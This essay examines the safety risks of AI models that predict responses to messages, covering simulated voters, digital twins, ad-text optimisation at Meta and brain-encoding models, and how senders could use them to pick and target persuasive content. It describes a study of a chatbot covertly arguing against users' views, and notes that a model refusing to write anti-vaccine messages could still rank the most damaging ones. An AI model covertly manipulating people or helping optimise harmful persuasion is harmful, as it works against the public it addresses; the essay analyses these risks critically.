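# The safety of using response-predicting AI models to steer public opinion and emotion

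## How predicting a response becomes a way to influence it

A response predictor is an AI model that estimates how a person, an audience or a population will react to a message, a video or a policy. Researchers use them to plan surveys and experiments. Campaigns, advertisers and online platforms can use the same estimates for steering, which means choosing what people see or hear to move their opinions or emotions in a predetermined direction.

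Suppose a campaign for a Senate seat in Ohio writes twelve versions of a thirty-second advertisement. Staff feed them to a model, which scores each version by predicting how the state's voters would react. The campaign buys airtime for the highest-scoring version and drops the other eleven. Voters take no part in that choice, but if the scores are any good, some voters will end up with slightly different views than they would have if the staff had picked by instinct.

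The model in this example would probably be a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train it to predict the next words in a very large body of text. In much of that text, people give their opinions, so a user can tell the model to answer as a retired nurse in Toledo who distrusts both parties, then as a young father in Columbus, and so on for a few thousand invented people. These are called simulated respondents, silicon samples or synthetic voters, and each advertisement's score is the average of their answers. Other response predictors use clicks, viewing time or brain scans and don't produce opinions in words, but a sender can use their scores in the same way.

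### The steps from data to influence

The campaign's work runs through seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Past responses | Surveys, experiments, clicks, votes | Records of how people reacted, and to what |
| Response predictor | Those records, or a general language model plus descriptions of voters | A model that can score any message |
| Candidate messages | A goal and a writer, human or machine | Twelve versions of the advertisement |
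| Selection | The twelve versions and their scores | One version to run |
| Delivery | The winner, a budget, a target audience | Views by real people |
| Measurement | Reactions of people who saw it and people who did not | An estimate of what the advertisement changed |
| Retraining | The new reactions | An updated predictor |

Facebook's owner, Meta, has put most of this chain into commercial use. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that suggests new wordings to advertisers. The data on past responses came from advertisers who had tried several texts for the same ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience fixed. The researchers paired texts that drew different numbers of clicks per view, marked the one with more as preferred, and used the pairs to train a reward model that scores ad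 text. They also tried predicting the click rate directly, but that version was worse at telling similar texts apart, which they needed for ranking. A language model then wrote ad text, the reward model scored it, and training pushed the language model towards text that scored higher. The reward model therefore shaped how the language model wrote, rather than only choosing among finished texts.

Advertisers could edit or ignore the model's suggestions, and could submit up to five versions of an ad. Facebook's delivery system then favoured the versions that performed best. The researchers randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either the new model or an older one that only imitated good ads. Over ten weeks in early 2024, the new model raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The team had trained the model once, on historical data, and describes training it on the results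 of its own ads as a next step. The study measured clicks as a stand-in for purchases, and did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

Political campaigns already use a looser form of the feedback step. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that bots that text voters in a candidate's voice also collect information about what each voter wants, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages.

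### Measuring what a message changed

The campaign can measure the effect of version seven with a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who sees the message. With enough people, those who see it and those who don't start out nearly alike, so a later difference between the group averages comes from the message. This difference is called the treatment effect. Asking viewers for their opinions afterwards isn't enough to measure it, because people who sit through a political advertisement may have liked the candidate to begin with.

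American campaigns do this routinely. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. A campaign uploaded several videos. Swayable recruited people online and assigned each person one of the videos or a placebo, such as a public service film about texting while driving. It then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. If the placebo group averages 48 and the group that saw a particular video averages 50, that video's treatment effect is 2 percentage points.

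A percentage point is one unit on a percentage scale and is easy to confuse with a percentage change. Meta's click rate rose by about 0.2 percentage points. Because the rate started so low, that rise was a 6.7% improvement by the researchers' estimate.

Correlation, written r, describes how closely two sets of numbers move together, from -1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they rise and fall exactly together). If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points for three advertisements and the real effects are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is double the real effect. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher commenting in 2026 on tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, notes a similar pattern, in which the model was often good at ranking messages but predicted effects about twice their real size. The ranking is enough for a campaign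 choosing among twelve advertisements, but a campaign deciding how much to spend, or a regulator assessing how much harm the winning advertisement could do, also needs to know the size of the effects.

### Predicting opinion and predicting change

Steering people's opinions depends on predicting how a given message would change what they think, which is a different task from predicting what they think now. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Allen Porter (2026) imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters think. The model gives a single fluent answer covering the arguments that worked, the groups that may have moved and the message to use next. Those are separate predictions, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

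A model can estimate opinion accurately and still be wrong about a message's effect, or the reverse. Let A be the true average opinion among people who saw the message and B the average among people who did not, so that the true effect is A − B. If the model's estimates of these averages are off by a and b, its predicted effect is (A + a) − (B + b), and the error in the effect is a − b. A model that puts support 10 points too high in both groups therefore gets the effect exactly right, even though its estimates of opinion are poor. If a model is instead 2 points too high for people who saw the message and 2 points too low for those who did not, its estimates of opinion are close, but it turns a true effect of 1 point into a predicted effect of 5.

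Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models predict how each participant would respond in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour, which covered 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions, which are standard statistical formulas fitted to human answers, but their errors on treatment effects were roughly twice as large. All three were small, cheap models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the size of the gap may be different for newer models.

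A campaign has to set up its predictor before the advertisement runs, when it can check predictions only against the answers of people who have not seen it. Li and Ji imitated this situation by using only the untreated group to choose among prompts (the instructions given to the model). The prompt that best matched that group's answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Matching last week's poll therefore does not show that a vendor's synthetic voters can be used to pick a persuasive advertisement. More important for safety, a model that predicts poll answers badly may still be useful for persuasion.

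A forecast of change can cover the average shift across an audience or the shifts among particular kinds of people within it. *Language Models as Opinion Models* (Brannon, 2025) used language models to forecast both across 28 randomised experiments. Further training on news coverage from the time of the experiments greatly improved the forecasts, but the gains weakened for experiments and demographic groups left out of the training. A sender who can forecast individual differences well can also use those forecasts to choose whom to send the message to.

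### From real audiences to simulated ones

Political campaigns were predicting voters' behaviour long before language models existed. They used polls to learn what people thought and focus groups, which are small moderated discussions, to learn why. Advertisers ran A/B tests, showing two versions of an ad to random parts of an audience and keeping the better one. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes campaigns that gave voters a "support score", predicting whom they preferred, and a "responsiveness score", predicting how they would react to being contacted. A voter with a support score of 50 might have strong views that the campaign could not predict, so the score did not mean the voter was undecided. Campaigns needed randomised experiments to learn who would respond, and even then Nickerson and Rogers thought responsiveness was difficult to predict.

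All the older ways of measuring change require testing each new message on real people. The experiments that Hewitt and colleagues studied used, on average, between about 350 and 720 people per advertisement, depending on the type of race. At that rate, testing the Ohio campaign's twelve versions would take between about 4,200 and 8,600 people, not counting the placebo group. A general language model can predict responses to all twelve within minutes, and can do the same for a thousand versions nobody would have paid to test.

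Hewitt and colleagues sorted 617 advertisements by tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features that strategists care about, and found that none of these features reliably identified the persuasive ones. What seemed to work in 2018 often failed in 2020. They suggest there may be no alternative to experiments. A model that could rank unseen advertisements in a new election would be an alternative. Campaigns still test on people, however. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts were the company's clients in 2025.

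In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab advises parties against using simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics. He accepts them for testing a message when the decision is minor and the simulation is good enough. This is sensible advice for a party that wants to avoid a blunder, but it does less to protect voters, because steering them requires testing messages.

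### Safe for the people on the receiving end

For those people, safety depends on whether the predictions are good enough to give the sender power, what happens when someone optimises against those predictions, and who could check the process or refuse to take part.

A predictor's power here means how much further a sender can move an audience with it than by spending the same money without it. This power is limited by how much the available messages differ in their effects. In the Swayable archive, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018 and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. An advertisement one standard deviation better than average added a further 1.5 points in 2018 but only 0.3 in the presidential race. These effects were measured immediately after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in the field, although their simulations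 suggest that picking a better advertisement could still decide a close election.

A message also has to reach people to influence them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and instructed it to argue covertly against some users' views on a universal basic income. After eight weeks, the subject had never come up for 40% of those users, even though the researchers had added features to raise it more often. Support for the policy moved by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that question. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 percentage points. A model trained on open conversations could predict their effect accurately but still greatly overstate the effect of a covert campaign.

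Choosing messages by their predicted effect favours those the model overrates. Its score for any message is the true effect plus some error, so the highest-scoring of twelve versions wins partly because it is effective and partly because the model overestimates it. The more versions a campaign tries, the greater the risk that the winner is simply overrated. At Meta the language model tended to produce overlong text, and the researchers had to subtract points for length. Excess length is easier to notice than a winning message that frightens or misleads people, and a score that measures only how much a message moves people doesn't penalise either. Bickley points out that a model which refuses to write anti-vaccine messages could still help someone find the most damaging ones in an existing collection. If the sender then retrains the model on the results, its next predictions are based on an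 audience that the previous round has already changed.

Testing on simulated respondents removes a check that real people provide, since real people can decline the survey, walk out of the focus group or tell a reporter what they saw. Outsiders also rarely see how the work is done. Nickerson and Rogers describe campaigns as treating their analytic methods as secret weapons, and researchers could study the Swayable archive only because the company's contracts allowed it to share the data. Even a well-meaning user may not know whether the model suits the task. Luke Hewitt, who led the Swayable analysis and has also tested language models as forecasters, told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that users need to ask whether their case is close enough to those on which somebody has validated the model. He said that in most instances he did not think the field had that level of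 confidence yet. To check the Ohio campaign, an outsider would need access to its model, the eleven rejected advertisements with their scores, and a comparison with people who never saw version seven.

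## Predicting opinions and message effects with simulated people

To score an advertisement with simulated respondents, the Ohio campaign first needs profiles, each a line or two listing a simulated person's traits, such as age, sex, race, education, income, religion and party. Staff can make up the profiles, copy them from people in a real survey, or draw them from population tables so that the mix matches the state's electorate. They then put each profile into a prompt with the advertisement's script, a question such as how likely the person is to vote for the candidate, and an instruction to reply as that person would.

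For each profile, the model then returns either a single answer, such as "somewhat likely", or a probability for every possible answer. Staff average the results, giving extra weight to kinds of voters who are underrepresented among the profiles.

That average is a simulated poll, and estimating a treatment effect requires two of them. Staff ask the same 1,000 profiles the question once after a script about texting while driving and once after version seven. If the averages are 48 and 52, the predicted effect is 4 percentage points. In a real experiment, different people see the two scripts, so chance differences between the groups add noise to the result. A model can answer as the same retired nurse in both conditions, which removes that noise, but the prediction can still be wrong if the model simulates nurses' reactions inaccurately.

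A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to about 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and money. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering them over four sessions. The researchers pasted each person's full record, about 128,000 characters, into the prompt and left the model unchanged. Other teams use interviews; Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) describes one such system, which simulates the attitudes of more than 1,000 real people. Campaigns can use ordinary profiles to choose messages for a kind of voter, and accurate twins could let them choose messages for a particular person.

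### Forecasting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence that simulated people can predict persuasion comes from a 2026 *Nature* study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as representative Americans under each condition, then compared the differences between the simulated averages with the real differences.

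The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, whose results could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the accuracy. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for studies that appeared after the training data ended, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

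GPT-4 overestimates effect sizes twofold, which a campaign could correct by halving every prediction if the factor is stable. Bickley reports that the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, so a campaign with experienced staff would gain some accuracy by consulting both.

The correlation of 0.85 comes from pooling effects across very different experiments, so it doesn't show that a model can pick the best of twelve advertisements. For example, two experiments might test three messages each, with true effects of 8, 9 and 10 points for messages about an obscure local tax and 1, 2 and 3 for messages about abortion. If a model predicts 10, 9 and 8 for the tax messages and 3, 2 and 1 for the abortion messages, it ranks the messages backwards within each experiment, and a campaign that trusted it would choose the worst message both times. The correlation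 across all six messages is still 0.90, because the model correctly predicts that opinions on the tax are easier to move than opinions on abortion.

More generally, let *f* be the share of the variation in effects that lies between experiments, and suppose it is the same for true and predicted effects. Then

pooled correlation = *f* × (correlation between experiments) + (1 − *f*) × (correlation within experiments).

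The pooled correlation is 0.82 if *f* is 0.8, the correlation between experiments is 0.95, and the correlation within them is 0.3. Only the within-experiment correlation of 0.3 is useful to a campaign choosing among twelve scripts for the same candidate.

Megastudies, which test many treatments side by side, usually on the same outcome, come closer to the campaign's problem. Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 15 of them with 606 effects, about 40 each. The correlations were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Matching the experts for a few dollars is still worthwhile for a campaign that would otherwise ask its consultants.

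The lower correlations probably come partly from measurement error in the experiments, not only from worse forecasting. When messages have similar effects, this error can be larger than the differences between them. The effects of the 2020 presidential advertisements in the Swayable archive, for instance, had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points. If an experiment measured each effect with a typical error of 1 point, even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with the measured ones. A predictor can therefore look better than it is in a pooled correlation and worse than it is in a correlation within one noisy experiment.

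Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined misuse by testing whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A request to rank posts this way can look just like a health agency's request to find its most reassuring leaflet. Bickley concludes that safeguards may need to cover ranking, optimising and targeting harmful persuasion, as well as writing it. A company can try to enforce such safeguards on its own service, but not on a model that someone has downloaded.

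### Training on past experiments

GPT-4 is a general-purpose model. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tried to build one specifically to forecast experiments. They assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments, and used it to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on a narrower task. Their best model started from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

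The fine-tuned model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better than the original model's on studies not used in the fine-tuning, according to the published abstract. Another version of the paper reports a 26% gain and adds that the small model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o by 13%. The gain was 71% when the researchers trained the model on some conditions of a study and tested it on the others. A campaign would be in a similar position if it had tested four advertisements on real people and wanted predicted scores for eight more. Each experiment a campaign runs could therefore improve its model's predictions for the next batch.

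These percentages measure how well the model reproduced people's answers, not how well it predicted the differences between conditions. Li and Ji's climate experiment showed that a model can improve at one and get worse at the other, so the gain for a sender who wants to change opinions could be smaller or larger than 71%. Kolluri and colleagues released their data, models and code, so researchers can check the work, and a campaign or foreign government can build on it without asking an AI company for access.

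### Errors in simulated opinion

AI models have done much worse in tests of predicting what people think now. In an early study, *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT pose as different Americans and rate 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a major national survey, but individual ratings varied too little between simulated people. According to a later review by the polling company Verasight, the same prompt also gave different results over three months.

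The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared digital twins with high-quality polls in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. A campaign that sees near-unanimous support in a simulation may conclude that an issue is settled when a large minority disagrees.

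Elections offer a stricter test, because a model can't have been trained on results that don't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races. The team drew 1,000 profiles per state from a detailed population table, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 results and current party loyalties. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that each simulated person would vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

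| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The typical error here is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses more weight because it squares each miss before averaging. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially when synthetic surveys perform poorly, and it built the simulation that performed worse here. Another company's system might do better. The two methods also differed by only one race in the number of winners they predicted correctly. Still, the team used a current model and prepared the profiles carefully, and elections are among the most heavily documented kinds of public opinion.

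Most of the gap between the simulation and the polls came from their shared lean towards Republicans. Shifting every forecast by the same amount to remove the lean would leave a typical error of about 6.0 points for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. These figures are the square root of the squared typical error minus the squared lean.

The simulation was least accurate for young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups have weaker ties to a party, so a profile gives the model less information to predict from. They are also the people many campaigns most want to persuade.

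Simulated people match real polls more closely on familiar questions. In an earlier test, Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on which party people wanted to run Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Adding respondents to a real survey reduces random error because each one brings new information, but simulated people all draw on the same model. Using newer models and adding live news didn't help either.

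### What a twin adds

Digital twins are an attempt to fix this by supplying the missing information about each person. Earlier results looked promising. In a study that built twins from two-hour interviews, the twins matched people's answers on a long-running national survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it.

Peng and colleagues invited the people their twins were modeled on to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to sharing misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions. The studies involved 1,784 people, and the researchers compared 164 outcomes. To measure accuracy, they divided the difference between a person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated how closely the twins'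 answers followed the differences between people.

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 63%. Adding hundreds of the person's answers to age, sex, party and the other basic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. The twins' average answers were not much better, typically missing the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. By the researchers' comparison, asking ten real people would give about as good an estimate.

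The results differ from those of the interview study partly because the two teams correlated different things. The interview study compared answers across many questions for one person at a time. A model can score well on that measure by predicting that nearly everyone approves of some things and disapproves of others. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for one question at a time, so a model scores well only if it can tell people apart. As with the pooled experiments, good performance on easy differences can hide poor performance on hard ones.

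For now, someone who receives a political message has less to fear from a digital twin's predictions about them individually than the marketing suggests. But a weak correlation can still help a sender sort a large population. If the correlation between predicted and true scores is 0.2 and both follow bell-shaped distributions, the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores will have a true average about 0.35 standard deviations above the population average. A sender with millions of names can benefit from that difference even though many of the individual predictions will be wrong.

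Peng and colleagues also found the twins too rational. The press release for the study's publication in *Science Advances*, carried in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, adds that the twins were more optimistic than people about human behaviour and technology. An overly rational twin might underestimate the effect of a message that works by frightening people or exploiting a lapse in reasoning. A campaign that tested such a message only on twins could drop it as weak, or run it without realising how strongly people would react.

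### Why poor polls can still rank messages

The experiments and the polls look contradictory partly because researchers score them differently. Ashokkumar and colleagues' main result is a correlation, which doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size, while Verasight's is an error in points. Verasight's simulation also looks good when scored by correlation. It got the direction of most differences between groups of voters right but understated their size, and its correlation with a large poll of voters was 0.79. GPT-4's forecasts of the experiments look much less impressive when scored on size than their correlation of 0.85 suggests.

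Predicting a message's effect is also a different task from predicting opinions. If a model leans towards the Republicans, as GPT-6-sol does, the lean cancels out of the predicted effect as long as it is the same with and without the message. In an experiment, the prompt also contains the message whose effect the model has to predict, whereas an opinion poll depends on everything people have heard lately, much of which is in neither the prompt nor the training data. This would explain why THESEUS did so badly on newer questions, though nobody has isolated that cause.

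Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a survey of 996 Americans by Prolific, which sells researchers access to human participants. The researchers tried several ways of reproducing the survey results with AI. Simulating each person from a demographic profile tripled the error in the spread of answers compared with asking the model to estimate the overall split. But the method that was worst at reproducing the spread was among the best at naming the most popular answer.

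There is also evidence that simulated treatment effects are unreliable. When the creators of the dataset behind Peng and colleagues' twins first tested them, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Li and Ji's small models predicted effects with larger errors than simple regressions did. On balance, current models are probably useful for discarding weak messages and choosing between clearly different approaches, but much less reliable for picking the best of several near-identical scripts. Their poor record at predicting poll results therefore does little to protect the public from steering.

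### Groups the models misjudge

Errors are usually larger for groups than for the whole population, because opposite errors cancel in the total. Suppose a sample is half Democrats, 90% of whom disapprove of the president, and half Republicans, 10% of whom disapprove. A model that estimates 77% and 23% is off by 13 points for each group but gets the total of 50% exactly right. THESEUS showed this pattern, pulling every party group towards an even split. Its error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, but 6.6 for the whole sample. A campaign therefore can't infer from a vendor's accuracy on national totals that its estimates for each group are reliable.

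Pew found that models exaggerate differences between groups, but Verasight found that they shrink them. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in their attitudes. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found both errors, depending on the topic.

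The way a model gives its answers could make differences between groups look either too large or too small. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, and the model gives every simulated person their group's most common answer, simulated support becomes 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the true figures are 60% and 90%, simulated support is 100% in both groups, and the 30-point gap disappears. Prolific's results fit this explanation, because its simulated people converged on stereotyped answers, and asking for probabilities instead of one forced answer cut the error by 35% to 48%. This can't be the full explanation, since Verasight asked for probabilities and still got differences that were too small.

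Ratto found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average, which is the study's most damaging result for targeting messages. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues' twins had a similar bias towards people with more education and income.

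Models can also predict differences between groups that don't exist among real people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), another audit, changed one demographic detail in a profile at a time and found that every detail affected the models' responses, even where human data showed no such effect. If the Ohio campaign changes "white" to "Black" in its profiles and version nine overtakes version seven, the new ranking may have nothing to do with the views of Black voters in Ohio. The campaign can't tell this from the scores, so it sends those voters version nine.

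When a simulation misjudges a group, the campaign loses a little persuasive power, but the people in that group get political messages fitted to a caricature that they had no chance to correct, because nobody asked them. Futurism reported on an early Verasight test in which GPT-4o-mini overstated Black Americans' disapproval of Trump by 15 percentage points. One party's campaign might use such a figure to give up on these voters, and the other might send them messages that assume an anger many of them don't feel. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but in Pew's 2026 results, Black adults were still among the groups with especially large errors.

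A campaign that misjudges a group's opinions may still be able to influence that group. Pew's twins were especially unreliable about what Republicans think, while Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted the effects of messages somewhat more accurately for Republican and white samples than for others. The models and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but a campaign could plausibly be wrong about what Republicans believe and still predict fairly well which message will influence them. Both kinds of prediction appear to be weaker for Black adults. Better models would reduce the stereotyping but also make these groups easier to steer.

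Adding more personal data isn't an obvious remedy. *Necessary for What?* found that attitudes were flattened and reversed most sharply for religion and ethnic origin, which are among the most sensitive facts a campaign can hold about someone. A campaign that collected these facts would be using them where the predictions are least trustworthy.

An organisation could show the targeted version of a message to real members of the group before sending it. For small groups this is slow and expensive, which makes a simulation tempting. *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarises Verasight's first test, in which the errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest ones.

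## Predicting emotion, attention and brain response

Simulated respondents predict what people would say about a message, such as an advertisement. The sender may also want to know whether it will frighten people, hold their attention or be remembered, but people often describe such reactions badly. Brain-encoding models instead predict the brain activity that a video, sound recording or text would evoke, without scanning anyone.

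A functional MRI (fMRI) scanner would record that activity. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects this change, which peaks about five seconds after the sight or sound that caused it. A scan can therefore show where activity rose over several seconds, but not what happened within a fraction of a second.

### How TRIBE v2 predicts a brain scan

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe TRIBE v2, a brain-encoding model that Meta has released for anyone to download. If the Ohio campaign ran version seven of its advertisement through TRIBE v2, three existing AI models would first process the pictures, the soundtrack and the words separately. The video model looks at the preceding four seconds of footage, and the language model reads each word together with up to 1,024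 words before it. Meta's researchers kept all three models frozen, meaning that they did not train them any further, and used only the numbers the models compute internally to describe what they take in.

TRIBE v2 joins the three descriptions into one list of 1,152 numbers for each half-second of input. A transformer, the type of network that language models use, processes up to 100 seconds of these lists together, so its prediction for one moment can depend on the rest of the clip. A final layer turns the result into one value per second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The researchers also trained the model to predict activity in eight regions deeper in the brain. For a thirty-second advertisement, the model produces more than 600,000 numbers for the cortex alone, and none of them is labelled as, for example, "fear" or "interest".

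The researchers trained the model on 452 hours of scans from only 25 people. Four had watched six seasons of *Friends* and four films in the scanner, eight had listened to podcast stories, and the rest had watched short clips. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's predictions and the real scans. The model learns some settings for each person, but the researchers withhold the person's identity in a random tenth of cases so that it also learns to predict a typical viewer's response.

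The researchers then tested TRIBE v2 on 695 other people. On the best of four test datasets, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for the median person's own scan. Running TRIBE v2 is therefore a better way to learn how a typical brain responds to a film than scanning one person chosen at random, though a single person's scan is very noisy and so fairly easy to beat. Correlations were two to three times lower in the deep regions of the brain than in the cortex. Accuracy was still rising as the researchers added training data, so later versions will probably do better.

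d'Ascoli and colleagues present the model as a way to rehearse neuroscience experiments before paying for scanner time. When they showed it pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted activity in the areas that decades of real experiments have linked to each. They do not propose it for advertising, and they name as a fundamental limitation that it treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not model behaviour. Its predictions stop before the point at which a viewer shares, buys or votes.

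*Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) notes that TRIBE v2's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, forbids commercial use. This bars an agency from selling the model's scores to advertisers, but it less clearly bars a political party or government from using the model to win votes. A company could also train its own version. Meta's team needed a day on 128 graphics cards to process the videos, sounds and texts, then less than a day on a single card to train the model, using brain scans that other laboratories had collected.

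### Forecasting a crowd from a few scanned brains

The hope that predicted brain activity could help a sender comes from neuroforecasting, which uses brain activity measured in a small group to forecast what a large population will choose or share. An early example came by accident from a study of peer pressure. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that the neuroeconomist Gregory Berns scanned 27 teenagers in 2006 while they listened to 120 little-known songs from Myspace. Three years later, Berns heard one of the songs on *American Idol*.

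Berns and a colleague, Sara Moore, later compared the scans with sales figures for 87 of the songs. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* reports that strong responses in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that is active when people expect a reward, identified about a third of the songs that went on to succeed. The teenagers' own ratings did not correlate with sales. Antonio Rangel, another neuroeconomist quoted by Discover, said, "I would not invest in a company based on this".

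Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, designed a test in advance and scanned the brains of 30 people as they decided whether to contribute real money to 36 documentary projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Weeks later, half of the projects had reached their funding targets. A model using the group's brain activity classified 59.1% of outcomes correctly, compared with 52.9% for a model using the group's ratings and choices and 50% for guessing. A second study with 32 people and new projects gave similar figures of 61.1% and 55.8%. The nucleus accumbens was the only region examined whose activity forecast funding.

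But the scanned people's ratings predicted their own choices better than their brain activity did, with 86.4% accuracy compared with 57.8% for activity in the chosen brain regions. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people share an early emotional reaction, seen in the nucleus accumbens, and then add personal considerations that matter for their own decision but are of little use in predicting anyone else's. On this theory, scanning is more useful to a sender who wants to influence a crowd than to one who wants to influence a particular person.

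The advantage is small, though. On 36 projects, the difference between 59.1% and 52.9% is about two projects. The type of picture alone may predict success better. Projects with a picture of a face reached their target 83% of the time, those with a picture of text 50%, and those with a picture of a place 17%. There were 12 projects of each kind, so someone who predicted success for every face, failure for every place and guessed at random for text would expect to get 26 of the 36 right, or 72%. That rule was chosen after seeing the results, and brain activity still added information after the researchers controlled for the type of picture. Even so, a sender should compare any brain-based score with a prediction based on simple features of the content.

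*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) later tested how far such forecasts carry over to new audiences. It used scans from two earlier experiments, on crowdfunding and online videos, to forecast the choices of new internet samples of 2,956 and 992 people. Models using brain activity explained 25% and 22% of the variation in the items' popularity, compared with 10% and less than 1% for models using the scanned people's choices. Brain activity forecast even the choices of the quarter of the internet sample least similar to the scanned group in age, income and other traits, and scans of 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough. If this holds for political messages, a campaign could use scans to learn something about voters unlike anyone it had scanned, a task that simulated respondents do poorly.

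Links are much weaker in larger collections of messages. In *A neural model of valuation and information virality*, Scholz, Baek and colleagues (2017) scanned groups of 41 and 39 people who read about 80 *New York Times* articles, and linked activity in brain areas associated with value to how widely readers shared each article. In *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity*, a related analysis of *Times* articles, a reward-related pattern in one person's brain explained 1% of the variation in sharing in one study and 2% in another. Averaging over a group removes some of the noise in individual scans, so a group's forecast would be better, but still far too inaccurate for a campaign to rely on alone.

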